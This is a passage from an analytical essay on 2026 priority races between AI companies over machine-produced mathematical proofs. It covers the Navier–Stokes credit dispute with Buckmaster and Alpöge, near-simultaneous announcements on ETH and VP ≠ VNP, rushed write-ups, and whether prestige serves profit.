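| User data | He asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer | Nobody saw the pair's work before its release, but OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models |

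OpenAI's announcement supports Buckmaster on the first point. It describes people choosing easier problems, moving agents around and passing ideas between groups. Bubeck may still be right that none of this was mathematical help.

Buckmaster and Bubeck may disagree less about authorship than it sounds, because they seem to be talking about different papers. Buckmaster describes two proposals. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. Bubeck confirms that they discussed a rewrite with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he himself said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". In both accounts, Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name kept off OpenAI's result, but he didn't clearly try to take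 Alpöge off the Euler paper in either.

Alpöge later added that he had heard the call from the hallway, including an offer of a Millennium Prize if he took his name off the paper. OpenAI's Sam Altman says the company offered to suggest that the pair should receive the prize, which only the Clay Institute can award.

### Whether the pair's drafts helped OpenAI

Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and they had their Euler result thirteen days before OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August. The drafts could therefore have been in the training data, but the dates don't prove that they were, because a model that starts training in late August may not be trained on anything written that month. Buckmaster went too far on 8 September when he read the training date as an admission that OpenAI had used data from after their discovery.

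The type of account matters more. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. TNW points out that to settle the matter, outsiders would need to know what kind of account the pair had and whether its terms let OpenAI train on their drafts, and OpenAI would have to release its agents' logs. TNW also reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. His statement does not address whether OpenAI trained on the drafts.

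The similarity of the proofs is weak evidence either way. OpenAI says that they differ significantly and that its Euler result was for the unforced version. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports, however, that Bubeck accepted that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. After starting to read it, Alpöge thought it looked more like another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than the one they had just published. Buckmaster considered the forced route a warning sign because hardly anyone else was taking it. But two of the four official options allow a force, and the agents could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Teams that start from the same papers can easily arrive at similar proofs.

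Buckmaster wrote in his original statement that he was not accusing anyone of anything. By 13 October, according to The Week's *Proof* (2026), he and Alpöge were accusing OpenAI of ripping off their unpublished work.

### What OpenAI wanted

The rumour is the best evidence that prestige mattered, because it made OpenAI think that Anthropic had done something OpenAI had not, without making a Navier–Stokes proof any more useful to customers. Altman wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

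That is a wish for prestige more than for priority. OpenAI believed on 1 September that somebody had already solved two of the problems, so it could hardly expect to solve those first. When it had its proof, it offered to let the pair publish before it, though it might have hoped to publish first. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck promised the two of them "all the academic accolades". OpenAI kept for itself the public demonstration that its model could solve the problem. A company can give away the authorship of a proof and still gain most of the standing it wants, as long as everybody knows whose model did the work.

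Bubeck's reluctance to have Alpöge as an author may reflect the same concern for standing, since an Anthropic employee's name would have spoiled the demonstration. It may also have been commercial. He said he didn't know how to handle giving OpenAI's internal technology to an employee of its main rival, and a company that cared only about protecting its products would have had the same worry.

OpenAI's decision not to claim the $1 million is less informative about its motives than it seems. The computing had already cost more than that. Under the Clay Institute's rules, as summarised by TVP World, the solution would also have to appear in an approved outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance before the institute would consider an award. Declining the money shows that OpenAI wasn't working for the prize fund, but there was little reason to suspect that it was.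 OpenAI kept all the publicity, and its decision doesn't show whether that publicity was worth money.

One of the two other reasons OpenAI gives is that it wanted to test a sudden jump in its new model's ability. This fits the choice of problems, since a company interested only in matching the rumour would not have tried all the other open ones. The jump also explains why the effort succeeded, but not why it began within hours of the rumour. OpenAI itself says that the rumour and the jump together inspired the effort.

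The other reason is that OpenAI wanted to tell the public how fast AI was progressing. That would explain why it published the proof, and perhaps why it did so before releasing the model. But the public would have been nearly as well informed if OpenAI had waited a month. By then OpenAI and the pair might have settled who deserved what, and the pair could have finished their papers.

The motives of Buckmaster and Alpöge are easier to infer from the dates, at least for the last few days. They had an Euler proof on 15 August and meant to spend weeks making it readable, but released it on 7 September, the day after learning of OpenAI's result. They had nothing to sell, and Buckmaster was using his research funds to pay for his AI tools, including a large bill to OpenAI. Alpöge said he didn't care about being an author of the Navier–Stokes step, and that Buckmaster would disagree. Buckmaster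 said they released the proof because OpenAI's announcement would otherwise have given people a false picture of what had happened.

The pair also mentioned a result they were not ready to publish, because they had not finished checking it in Lean. They believed they had shown blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity. Galileo used an anagram to put a half-finished discovery on record. Mentioning a result in a public statement serves much the same purpose, although it gives rivals more information.

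Others were working on the same equations. Within three hours of the pair's release, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced that she and two colleagues had used a neural network to find a singularity for the unforced Euler equations. She said they had been working on it for much of the year and had just seen Buckmaster's announcement. Tao noted that the work still lacked a rigorous proof of stability. Her team may have hurried too, but the timing of one post is not enough to tell.

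### What the hurry cost

Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers and said the Euler write-up in particular "can only be described as AI slop". He blamed outside pressure, and said he and Alpöge would have preferred to spend weeks turning the models' proofs into something a mathematician could read from the first page.

In the protein races that Hill and Stein studied, competition was linked to less accurate structures. Here Lean checked the pair's logic, so they could rush without publishing a false theorem, but the hurry made their explanation worse. A machine-checked proof settles whether a statement is true, but mathematicians also read proofs to find ideas they can use elsewhere. OpenAI's proof had a similar weakness. Two weeks after its release, mathematicians told Brumfiel that they weren't learning much from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned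 nothing (so far)*, 2026).

On 3 September, before either team had published, Tao worried that an AI company might solve a problem privately, with enormous computing power, and leave the field with little to build on. He used Navier–Stokes as his example. During the week of the rumours, he proposed that AI companies compete to be first with a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. That contest would be much harder to judge, because nobody can specify an insight exactly in advance.

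After the announcements, Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project reaches its potential. He added that researchers may stop telling each other about promising directions (quoted in Willison, 2026). Oldenburg got scientists to publish by promising them priority, but that promise is worth less if a company can overtake them in days while their work is incomplete.

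The threat will probably grow as computing gets cheaper. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, called the Navier–Stokes effort a "very expensive process" but said that such costs tend to fall. Only a famous problem is worth chasing on a rumour when the attempt costs several million dollars, but if it cost several thousand, a company could also chase the problem a doctoral student is working on for a thesis.

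## Comparing races to announce results

We can't tell from one race whether finishes as close as the one over Navier–Stokes are typical, or what usually causes them. We can ask the same questions about several other races since 2025: who announced first and by how much, whether anyone delayed a finished result or rushed one out, and what they had to correct later. The last two rows of the table show how volume and speed affect the work, and are not examples of close finishes.

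| Case | First to announce | Gap | Held back or hurried | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | 2 days | DeepMind waited for official marking, OpenAI did not | None known |
| First Proof, February 2026 | OpenAI posted on the organisers' release day | Organisers fixed the date | One-week sprint | Mathematicians soon questioned at least one proof |
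| Unit distances, May 2026 | OpenAI | No known rival | Not known | None known |
| Unclonable encryption, 23 July 2026 | Ananth and Sahai, then Ragavan | 3 h 18 min | Neither team waited | Teams discussed merging their papers |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, almost together | Under a day | Anthropic had its core algorithm ten days earlier | OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker bound than its paper |
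| VP ≠ VNP, 23 November 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | 3 h 47 min | OpenAI says it had the result for 17 days | None known |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, 6 October 2026 | OpenAI | No single rival | Some manuscripts were weeks old | OpenAI withdrew 3 and revised 14 |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | No rival proof | Out four days after the work ended | Proof cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 |

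### Exams with a fixed date

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six hard problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of them, enough for a gold medal. In *Updates!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported winning $100 from a friend who had bet that no AI would win gold by December 2026.

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July and DeepMind on Monday 21 July. The dates don't show whose model was better or ready sooner, because both companies had to wait for that week's exam. Hassabis wrote that DeepMind had followed the organisers' request to wait until official markers had checked its result and the pupils had received their applause. OpenAI announced first because it had three former medallists mark its answers instead, which was quicker. It said it had waited for the end of the closing ceremony at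 an organiser's request.

In First Proof, eleven mathematicians published ten research problems on 5 February 2026 with their own answers encrypted, then released the answers on 14 February, much as an academy used to open a sealed note (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). OpenAI posted its attempts the day the answers came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the ten had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians had already found possible gaps in at least one of those six.

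As in the CASP protein contest, nobody could gain much by finishing early, but OpenAI still spent the week working intensively on the challenge. Human mathematicians gave its models "expert feedback", although the rules barred human mathematical input. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said they had not expected AI companies to put so much labour into the challenge.

### What a small gap can mean

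Some near-ties are luck. Suppose two companies independently finish the same proof, and each publishes at a random moment in the same period of length *T*. The chance that they publish within a time *g* of each other is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{g}{T}\right)^2$$

The chance of a gap of four hours or less in a 30-day period is 1.1 per cent. If the companies had 20 such results in common, the chance of at least one gap that small would be about 20 per cent. A single near-tie could therefore be a coincidence, but two in a month, on two of the best-known questions in theoretical computer science, are harder to explain by chance.

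The dates of rival teams' results can be linked in at least three ways. One company may have a finished result and publish it as soon as its rival publishes, so the announcements come close together though the discoveries may be weeks apart. The teams may be using the same model or the same recent papers, which tends to bring the discoveries themselves close together. Or one team may start work because it has heard that the other has finished, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

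To tell these apart, we need to know when each team began and when it had its result. Announcement dates are public, but those earlier dates usually come from the team that benefits from them.

### One talk and one model

The July case has the clearest explanation. Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop an interceptor from splitting a message into two copies that can both be read once the key is out. Researchers wanted an efficient scheme that was secure without extra assumptions. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard about the problem in a talk at Berkeley that month. Their two teams each gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

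Ragavan had the model work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it. Sahai and UC Santa Barbara's Prabhanjan Ananth ran it inside a UCLA system that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. on 23 July, and Ragavan submitted his that afternoon.

UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* confirms that neither team knew of the other. The overlap came out because Ragavan had sent a draft to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, one of Ananth's students, who heard about the second proof in a meeting the same day. So neither a rumour nor a team holding back its result can explain the timing. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. The model had changed since then, and anyone could pay to use it.

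Ananth said he had been mentally preparing for somebody else to get the result first, since everybody had access to ChatGPT. This access is a new reason to hurry. Scientists used to be able to guess who else had the skill to solve a problem, but here a person needed only a subscription, enough expertise to check the answer, and knowledge of the question.

### Finished results and their dates

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs exponentially many steps in the worst case, meaning at least 2^(*δn*) for some fixed *δ* above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced methods that need only 2^(*o*(*n*)) steps, where *o*(*n*)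 becomes a vanishing fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives 16 October as the date of the core discovery, which is Anthropic's date for its own algorithm. Anthropic posted its paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on the preprint site Hexagon at 10:12 p.m. California time on 26 October.

If the date is right, Anthropic did not get the idea from OpenAI's release. It may still have heard something before then, and OpenAI may have made its own discovery before 16 October. Anthropic was not necessarily withholding its result, since it had a paper to write and a Lean proof to finish. Most likely, both companies had the result, or nearly had it, and neither wanted to announce it even a day after the other.

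Anthropic and OpenAI weren't racing to give customers a faster algorithm. Voss reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only for puzzles with more than 10^10000 switches, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

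Both companies also announced their results first and left most of the human reading of the proofs for later. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one in its announcement. Szeider found that the weaker theorem is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but we would expect this kind of gap if OpenAI published before its Lean proof matched its paper.

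The timing of the November result is better documented. For a 2×2 grid of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large grids, both formulas have an enormous number of terms. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, which is written VP ≠ VNP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow called Anthropic's proof the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

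Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for some constant *c*. A polynomial such as *n*⁵ equals 2^(5 log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3, so it is weaker but still grows faster than any polynomial.

According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Anthropic's files went public at 5:43 a.m. Beijing time on 24 November and OpenAI's at 9:30 a.m., both on the afternoon of the 23rd in California. OpenAI wrote in its update log that it had obtained the result on 6 November. It published no evidence for that date and said it would let mathematicians decide who had priority.

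OpenAI probably had a proof before it saw Anthropic's. Its release included a 30-page paper and 440,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's Lean check of the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, more than four times the gap between these two releases. OpenAI's bound was also weaker than Anthropic's, and a team working from Anthropic's paper would have had little reason to settle for a weaker result. This doesn't confirm the date of 6 November, but it suggests that Anthropic's release determined when OpenAI published.

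Shared methods may explain why both companies had a proof in the same month. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought the techniques looked similar at first glance. Both proofs use a kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, an old method for constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, while 新智元 describes two separate routes.

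Anthropic's paper also cites an OpenAI manuscript. 新智元 doesn't identify it, but OpenAI's October collection had included a weaker result about permanents and determinants (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Each company gives the other a better starting point by publishing partial results.

### Seven hundred papers in a day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, and that only ten came with the prompts OpenAI had used.

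The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal in research at this level, and OpenAI withdrew under half a per cent of the 722 manuscripts. A better complaint is that OpenAI left outsiders to find out which papers were sound. OpenAI warned in its own notes that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

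One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated 18 September, so OpenAI had it for more than two weeks, and haste alone doesn't explain the error. OpenAI also published 722 papers at once, too many for experts to read closely in that time. If it had published 20, they might have caught the mistake.

Releasing so many results at once also affects other people's priority. Anyone close to solving one of those 372 problems lost the race that day, usually without having known they were in one. The Association for Human Mathematics, a campaign group of professional mathematicians, replied that nobody had asked for this work and called the release a display of power, not scholarship, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company welcomed scrutiny and that research manuscripts always go through corrections.

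One manuscript concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function, which control how the prime numbers are spread out, all have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. According to 新智元, Alpöge and Claude began work on the full hypothesis on 6 October, the day OpenAI released that result, and finished on 16 November.

OpenAI's release may have prompted them, but the only evidence is the timing. ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, had reported in August that Anthropic had tried the problem and failed, so an older ambition to solve it could also have played a part.

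Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. A version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported that his computer checks confirmed both. Nobody had to correct the theorem, so the early release did not reduce accuracy, but the version released five days later was better for readers who wanted to follow the argument.

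### The races nobody sees

A table of races can include only those that became public, and journalists are much more likely to notice two papers on one day than two papers three months apart. This selection makes AI races look closer than they usually are. The table also leaves out teams that gave up, because AI companies have no public archive like the Protein Data Bank.

In May, OpenAI disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It doesn't appear to have been racing anyone, since no other team is known to have been close. But outsiders would not know if another company had been working on the problem and dropped it when OpenAI announced the result.

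Companies also keep some results to themselves. In late 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government and issued a joint statement on 5 December, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026). They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and brought forward the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

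In this case, the two fiercest rivals in the field made a joint announcement. They had unusually strong reasons to do so, since a hasty paper could have helped criminals and the government was already involved. Researchers who prove an ordinary theorem have no such reason to wait. But the case shows that the companies can coordinate when they want to, and that a joint statement lets both take credit.

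### What the medallists objected to

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration stating that AI companies' push to solve famous problems harms mathematics. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains the full text.

They complained that companies often announce solutions in a rush, which leaves no time to write them up properly, pick out the new ideas or cite earlier work. They also objected that a company that wants only the solution to a famous problem can skip what makes the problem useful. Solving such a problem has usually required new understanding, which mathematicians then spend years simplifying and teaching.

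The July encryption papers show how easily hurried authors can miss earlier work. Just before posting, Ananth remembered that he had seen the model's scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year, and the new contribution was the proof that it was secure. Ananth knew the field well enough to catch this, but a company that releases hundreds of papers in dozens of fields has to rely much more on its model to find the right citations.

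Computer scientist Henry Yuen's experience shows how a rushed write-up can make a proof harder to understand. In 2016 he proved a theorem about quantum games and left a stronger version open, intending to return to it. OpenAI's model proved the stronger version in the summer of 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes awe, then disappointment with a paper that explains the routine parts at length and introduces its key idea deep inside, as if it were obvious. An OpenAI researcher had sent him the draft only a couple of days before the release, and he hadn't had time to read it.

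Yuen wished that OpenAI had spent "a couple more prompts" on the writing. If that would have been enough, OpenAI had time to improve the explanation but cared less about it than about the result. Mathematicians have since begun to improve OpenAI's papers themselves. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited volunteers to rewrite the papers and complete their citations. In contested protein projects, too, other teams later repaired much of the lost quality at their own expense.

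Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. If many mathematicians have to work together to interpret a machine's proof, that may make them decide what is worth understanding. He accepts that AI upsets a system that gives prestige to whoever first solves a hard problem, and compares this to satellite navigation making the skill of finding longitude obsolete.

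Nguyen works for one of the companies in the race, but his argument still deserves an answer. It is more convincing about understanding than about credit, because mathematicians can study a badly written proof later, whereas a missing citation can leave a young researcher without a job this year. The longitude comparison is also incomplete, because sailors get the information they wanted from a satellite, while mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, which they can't learn from a certificate that it is.

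Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who declined to sign the letter, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He sees a spectrum from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to its models but has never paid him.

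If Nguyen is right that many mathematicians have always loved solving problems for its own sake, the companies didn't bring that ambition in from outside. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, makes a harsher version of the argument. Universities have rewarded long lists of results for decades, he writes, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. Neither argument excuses poor citations, but both make it harder to treat the companies' pursuit of famous results as foreign to mathematics.

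### Faster models or faster announcements

In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett describes AI companies as racing to show what their models can do by solving the best-known problems. The dates fit that description. When the finish was close, competition seems to have moved announcements by hours or days. First Proof also increased research effort for about a week, as the Navier–Stokes rumour did later.

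None of these cases shows a company training a model sooner. Nine days is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must have entered First Proof with models it already had or was already training. The encryption teams used a commercially available product. The two companies' models could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis before outsiders knew there was a race to do so.

If OpenAI really had its proof of VP ≠ VNP on 6 November, it went 17 days without publishing while its main rival was proving one famous conjecture after another. A company desperate for priority would have posted a short paper at once and added the Lean proof later. OpenAI seems to have been fairly relaxed about being first until somebody else was, and only then to have worried a great deal about looking second-best.

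These efforts were also cheap by the industry's standards. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Spending that much would hardly delay a large training run, and a company could justify it without the prestige of a theorem.

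The contest could also affect model building more slowly. If proving famous theorems impresses people, a company has a reason to train its models to prove more of them, and skill at long proofs may carry over to programming and research. We can't tell from announcement dates whether this happens, because we would need to know how companies decide what to train for.

Yuen's experience suggests that the models were improving quickly. About a month before OpenAI sent him its proof, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it made little progress. When models improve that fast, a new one can solve many old problems at once that earlier models couldn't. Two companies with similar models would then often solve the same problem at about the same time, even if neither had been watching the other.

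## Testing whether prestige is only a route to profit

A company that wanted only money might still have pursued the Navier–Stokes proof, because a famous result can attract investors, customers and staff. If that is the proof's only appeal, the prestige share *s* is zero, and lower AI profits would slow the pursuit of scientific firsts as much as they slow everything else.

### What a famous result is worth

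Frontier developers depend on investors. Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. In 2026 the company raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that it filed in June to sell shares to the public. Investors can't try out a model that a company hasn't released, but they can read that it has solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Simon Willison estimates that OpenAI's attempt on the Millennium problems would have cost $15 million at public prices. At that price, the attempt would have paid for itself if it raised the company's value by one part in 57,000.

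It was also cheap advertising compared with OpenAI's sales and marketing costs for 2025, which Stan puts at close to $6 billion, or about $16 million a day.

The benefit to recruitment may be worth even more. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million. If a company could hire one such person for 6 per cent less because its models had proved a famous theorem, it would save $15 million and recover what it had spent. Sauermann and Roach found that more able scientists generally cared more about publishing, so a scientific reputation may attract them most.

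With benefits this large and costs this small, a profit motive could justify almost any headline proof, so it is hard to test the explanation on cheap projects. OpenAI also may not have calculated the benefits. It set its agents to work within about a day of hearing the rumour, which left little time to estimate how a proof would affect sales.

There is little direct evidence that scientific firsts bring in money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Nearly all of that growth came before the company announced any of its famous theorems in late 2026. Growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus,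 attributes the slowdown mainly to the models, because users disliked several versions of Claude and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Lower prices and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Its customers seem to care a great deal about whether a model does their work and what it costs.

The dates of Anthropic's share sale allow a rough test of whether prestige was sought to attract investors. Alpöge and Claude finished their work on the Riemann hypothesis on 16 November 2026. Two days later Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had suggested, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, the day after trading began. If news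 of the proof would have raised the price by 1 per cent, waiting cost the sellers about $800 million.

The company may have been passing up money, but the 17-million-line proof also needed checking, and US securities law restricts what a company can say in public while it is selling shares. Announcing a proof that turned out to be wrong could have caused legal trouble. Anthropic had earlier posted its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, the day it filed its prospectus publicly, which could suggest a wish to impress investors. But OpenAI announced its own refutation that day too, which explains the timing at least as well.

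### How small the headline results are

Axios reported that OpenAI executives, on a call with reporters, put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars". The $15 million estimate covers every problem OpenAI tried that week. The true cost could be lower, because public prices normally include a profit, or higher, because the internal model may be more expensive to run than the public one.

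Either way, it is tiny beside what these companies spend on research and training. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the FT figures that Stan reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a press report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Anthropic has since grown so fast that it spent $5.0 billion on computers rented at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the amended prospectus cited in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

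| Spending | Amount | Time taken to spend $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and development, 2025 | $19 billion | 7 hours |
| OpenAI, all computing, 2026 | about $50 billion | under 3 hours |
| Anthropic, training, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 32 hours |
| Anthropic, short-term computing, July to September 2026 | $5.0 billion | 7 hours |

OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the proof. If the company spends its $50 billion computing budget evenly through the year, it spends about $500 million every 88 hours. The whole Millennium effort cost about $15 million, or 3 per cent of that. A similar effort every month would cost $180 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between research and serving users. If the split is the same in 2026, twelve such efforts would use less than 1 per cent of the research half.

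So even if OpenAI pursued all of these theorems for prestige, doing so could barely have changed how soon it trained its next model.

We can't tell from the comparison why OpenAI spent the other 99 per cent. Someone who wants to be remembered as the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would spend money on the same chips, experiments and training runs as someone seeking profit. Epoch AI also notes that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Outsiders can't see why a researcher chose one experiment over another, and a wish for credit could influence thousands of those choices without appearing in the accounts.

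Investors limit this because they expect to get their money back, but they don't have full control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the company's seven founders 50.1 per cent of the shareholders' votes but no right to any profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Investors who bought the shares knew that founders who cared more about safety or glory than about profit could keep acting on that preference after the listing.

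### Methods that companies keep secret

To separate the motives, we need cases where a company must choose between more prestige and more profit. Secrecy is the most common case. Frontier developers say little about how they build their leading models, and so give up credit their researchers would otherwise get.

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the Lean version and an account of how it had organised the agents, but it described the model behind the agents only as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". It withheld how the model was made, which rivals would have paid a great deal to know, and gave away a theorem that nobody would have paid for. A company interested only in profit would have done the same, and this is probably the best evidence that prestige is only a route to profit.

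A private email suggests the same. In January 2016, when OpenAI was a few weeks old, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another co-founder, that it would be fine not to share the science as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the email in 2024 to answer a lawsuit from Musk, and it chose which emails to release. Still, Sutskever already saw openness partly as a way to hire people when OpenAI had nothing to sell.

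The value of the secrets is less clear. Epoch AI reasons that a company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments for each final training run. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed enough in their share listings to check this. MiniMax fitted the pattern and Z.ai didn't. With so few companies to compare, neither result is strong evidence.

A company may keep its methods secret for reasons other than profit. It may fear that criminals or hostile governments would misuse them, or it may want to win the next priority race, like the astronomers who published their discoveries as anagrams. If OpenAI had explained how to build its September model, other companies could have used the same method to prove the next theorem before OpenAI did.

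The company also loses less prestige through secrecy than its researchers do, because the public can admire what a model has done without knowing how it works. Secrecy therefore shows that companies put commercial advantage or safety ahead of their researchers' standing among other scientists, but not that the companies or their leaders care little about fame.

### Choices that cost money

Google's publication of the transformer in 2017 is only weak evidence that it valued scientific credit above profit. Other companies, including OpenAI, built their products on the design, but hardly anyone knew in 2017 what it would be worth. Google restricted such papers once their commercial value was obvious.

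AlphaFold is a better example of prestige as the main motive, because DeepMind chose a problem with little prospect of profit and then gave the predictions away. Even in this case, the company became less open as drug companies began paying.

OpenAI also took a commercial risk by releasing the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster was a paying customer who had put his drafts into its coding tool. Axios wrote that after the release, people asked whether researchers could safely use such tools on unpublished discoveries. A business interested only in sales would have good reason not to race its own users. Willison thinks OpenAI saw a chance to show off its latest model and didn't think hard about how scooping a customer would look.

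This case is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, so it may not have known at the start that it was racing a customer. It knew by the time it published, but mathematicians probably bring in very little of its revenue, and it could have thought worldwide publicity was worth angering a few of them.

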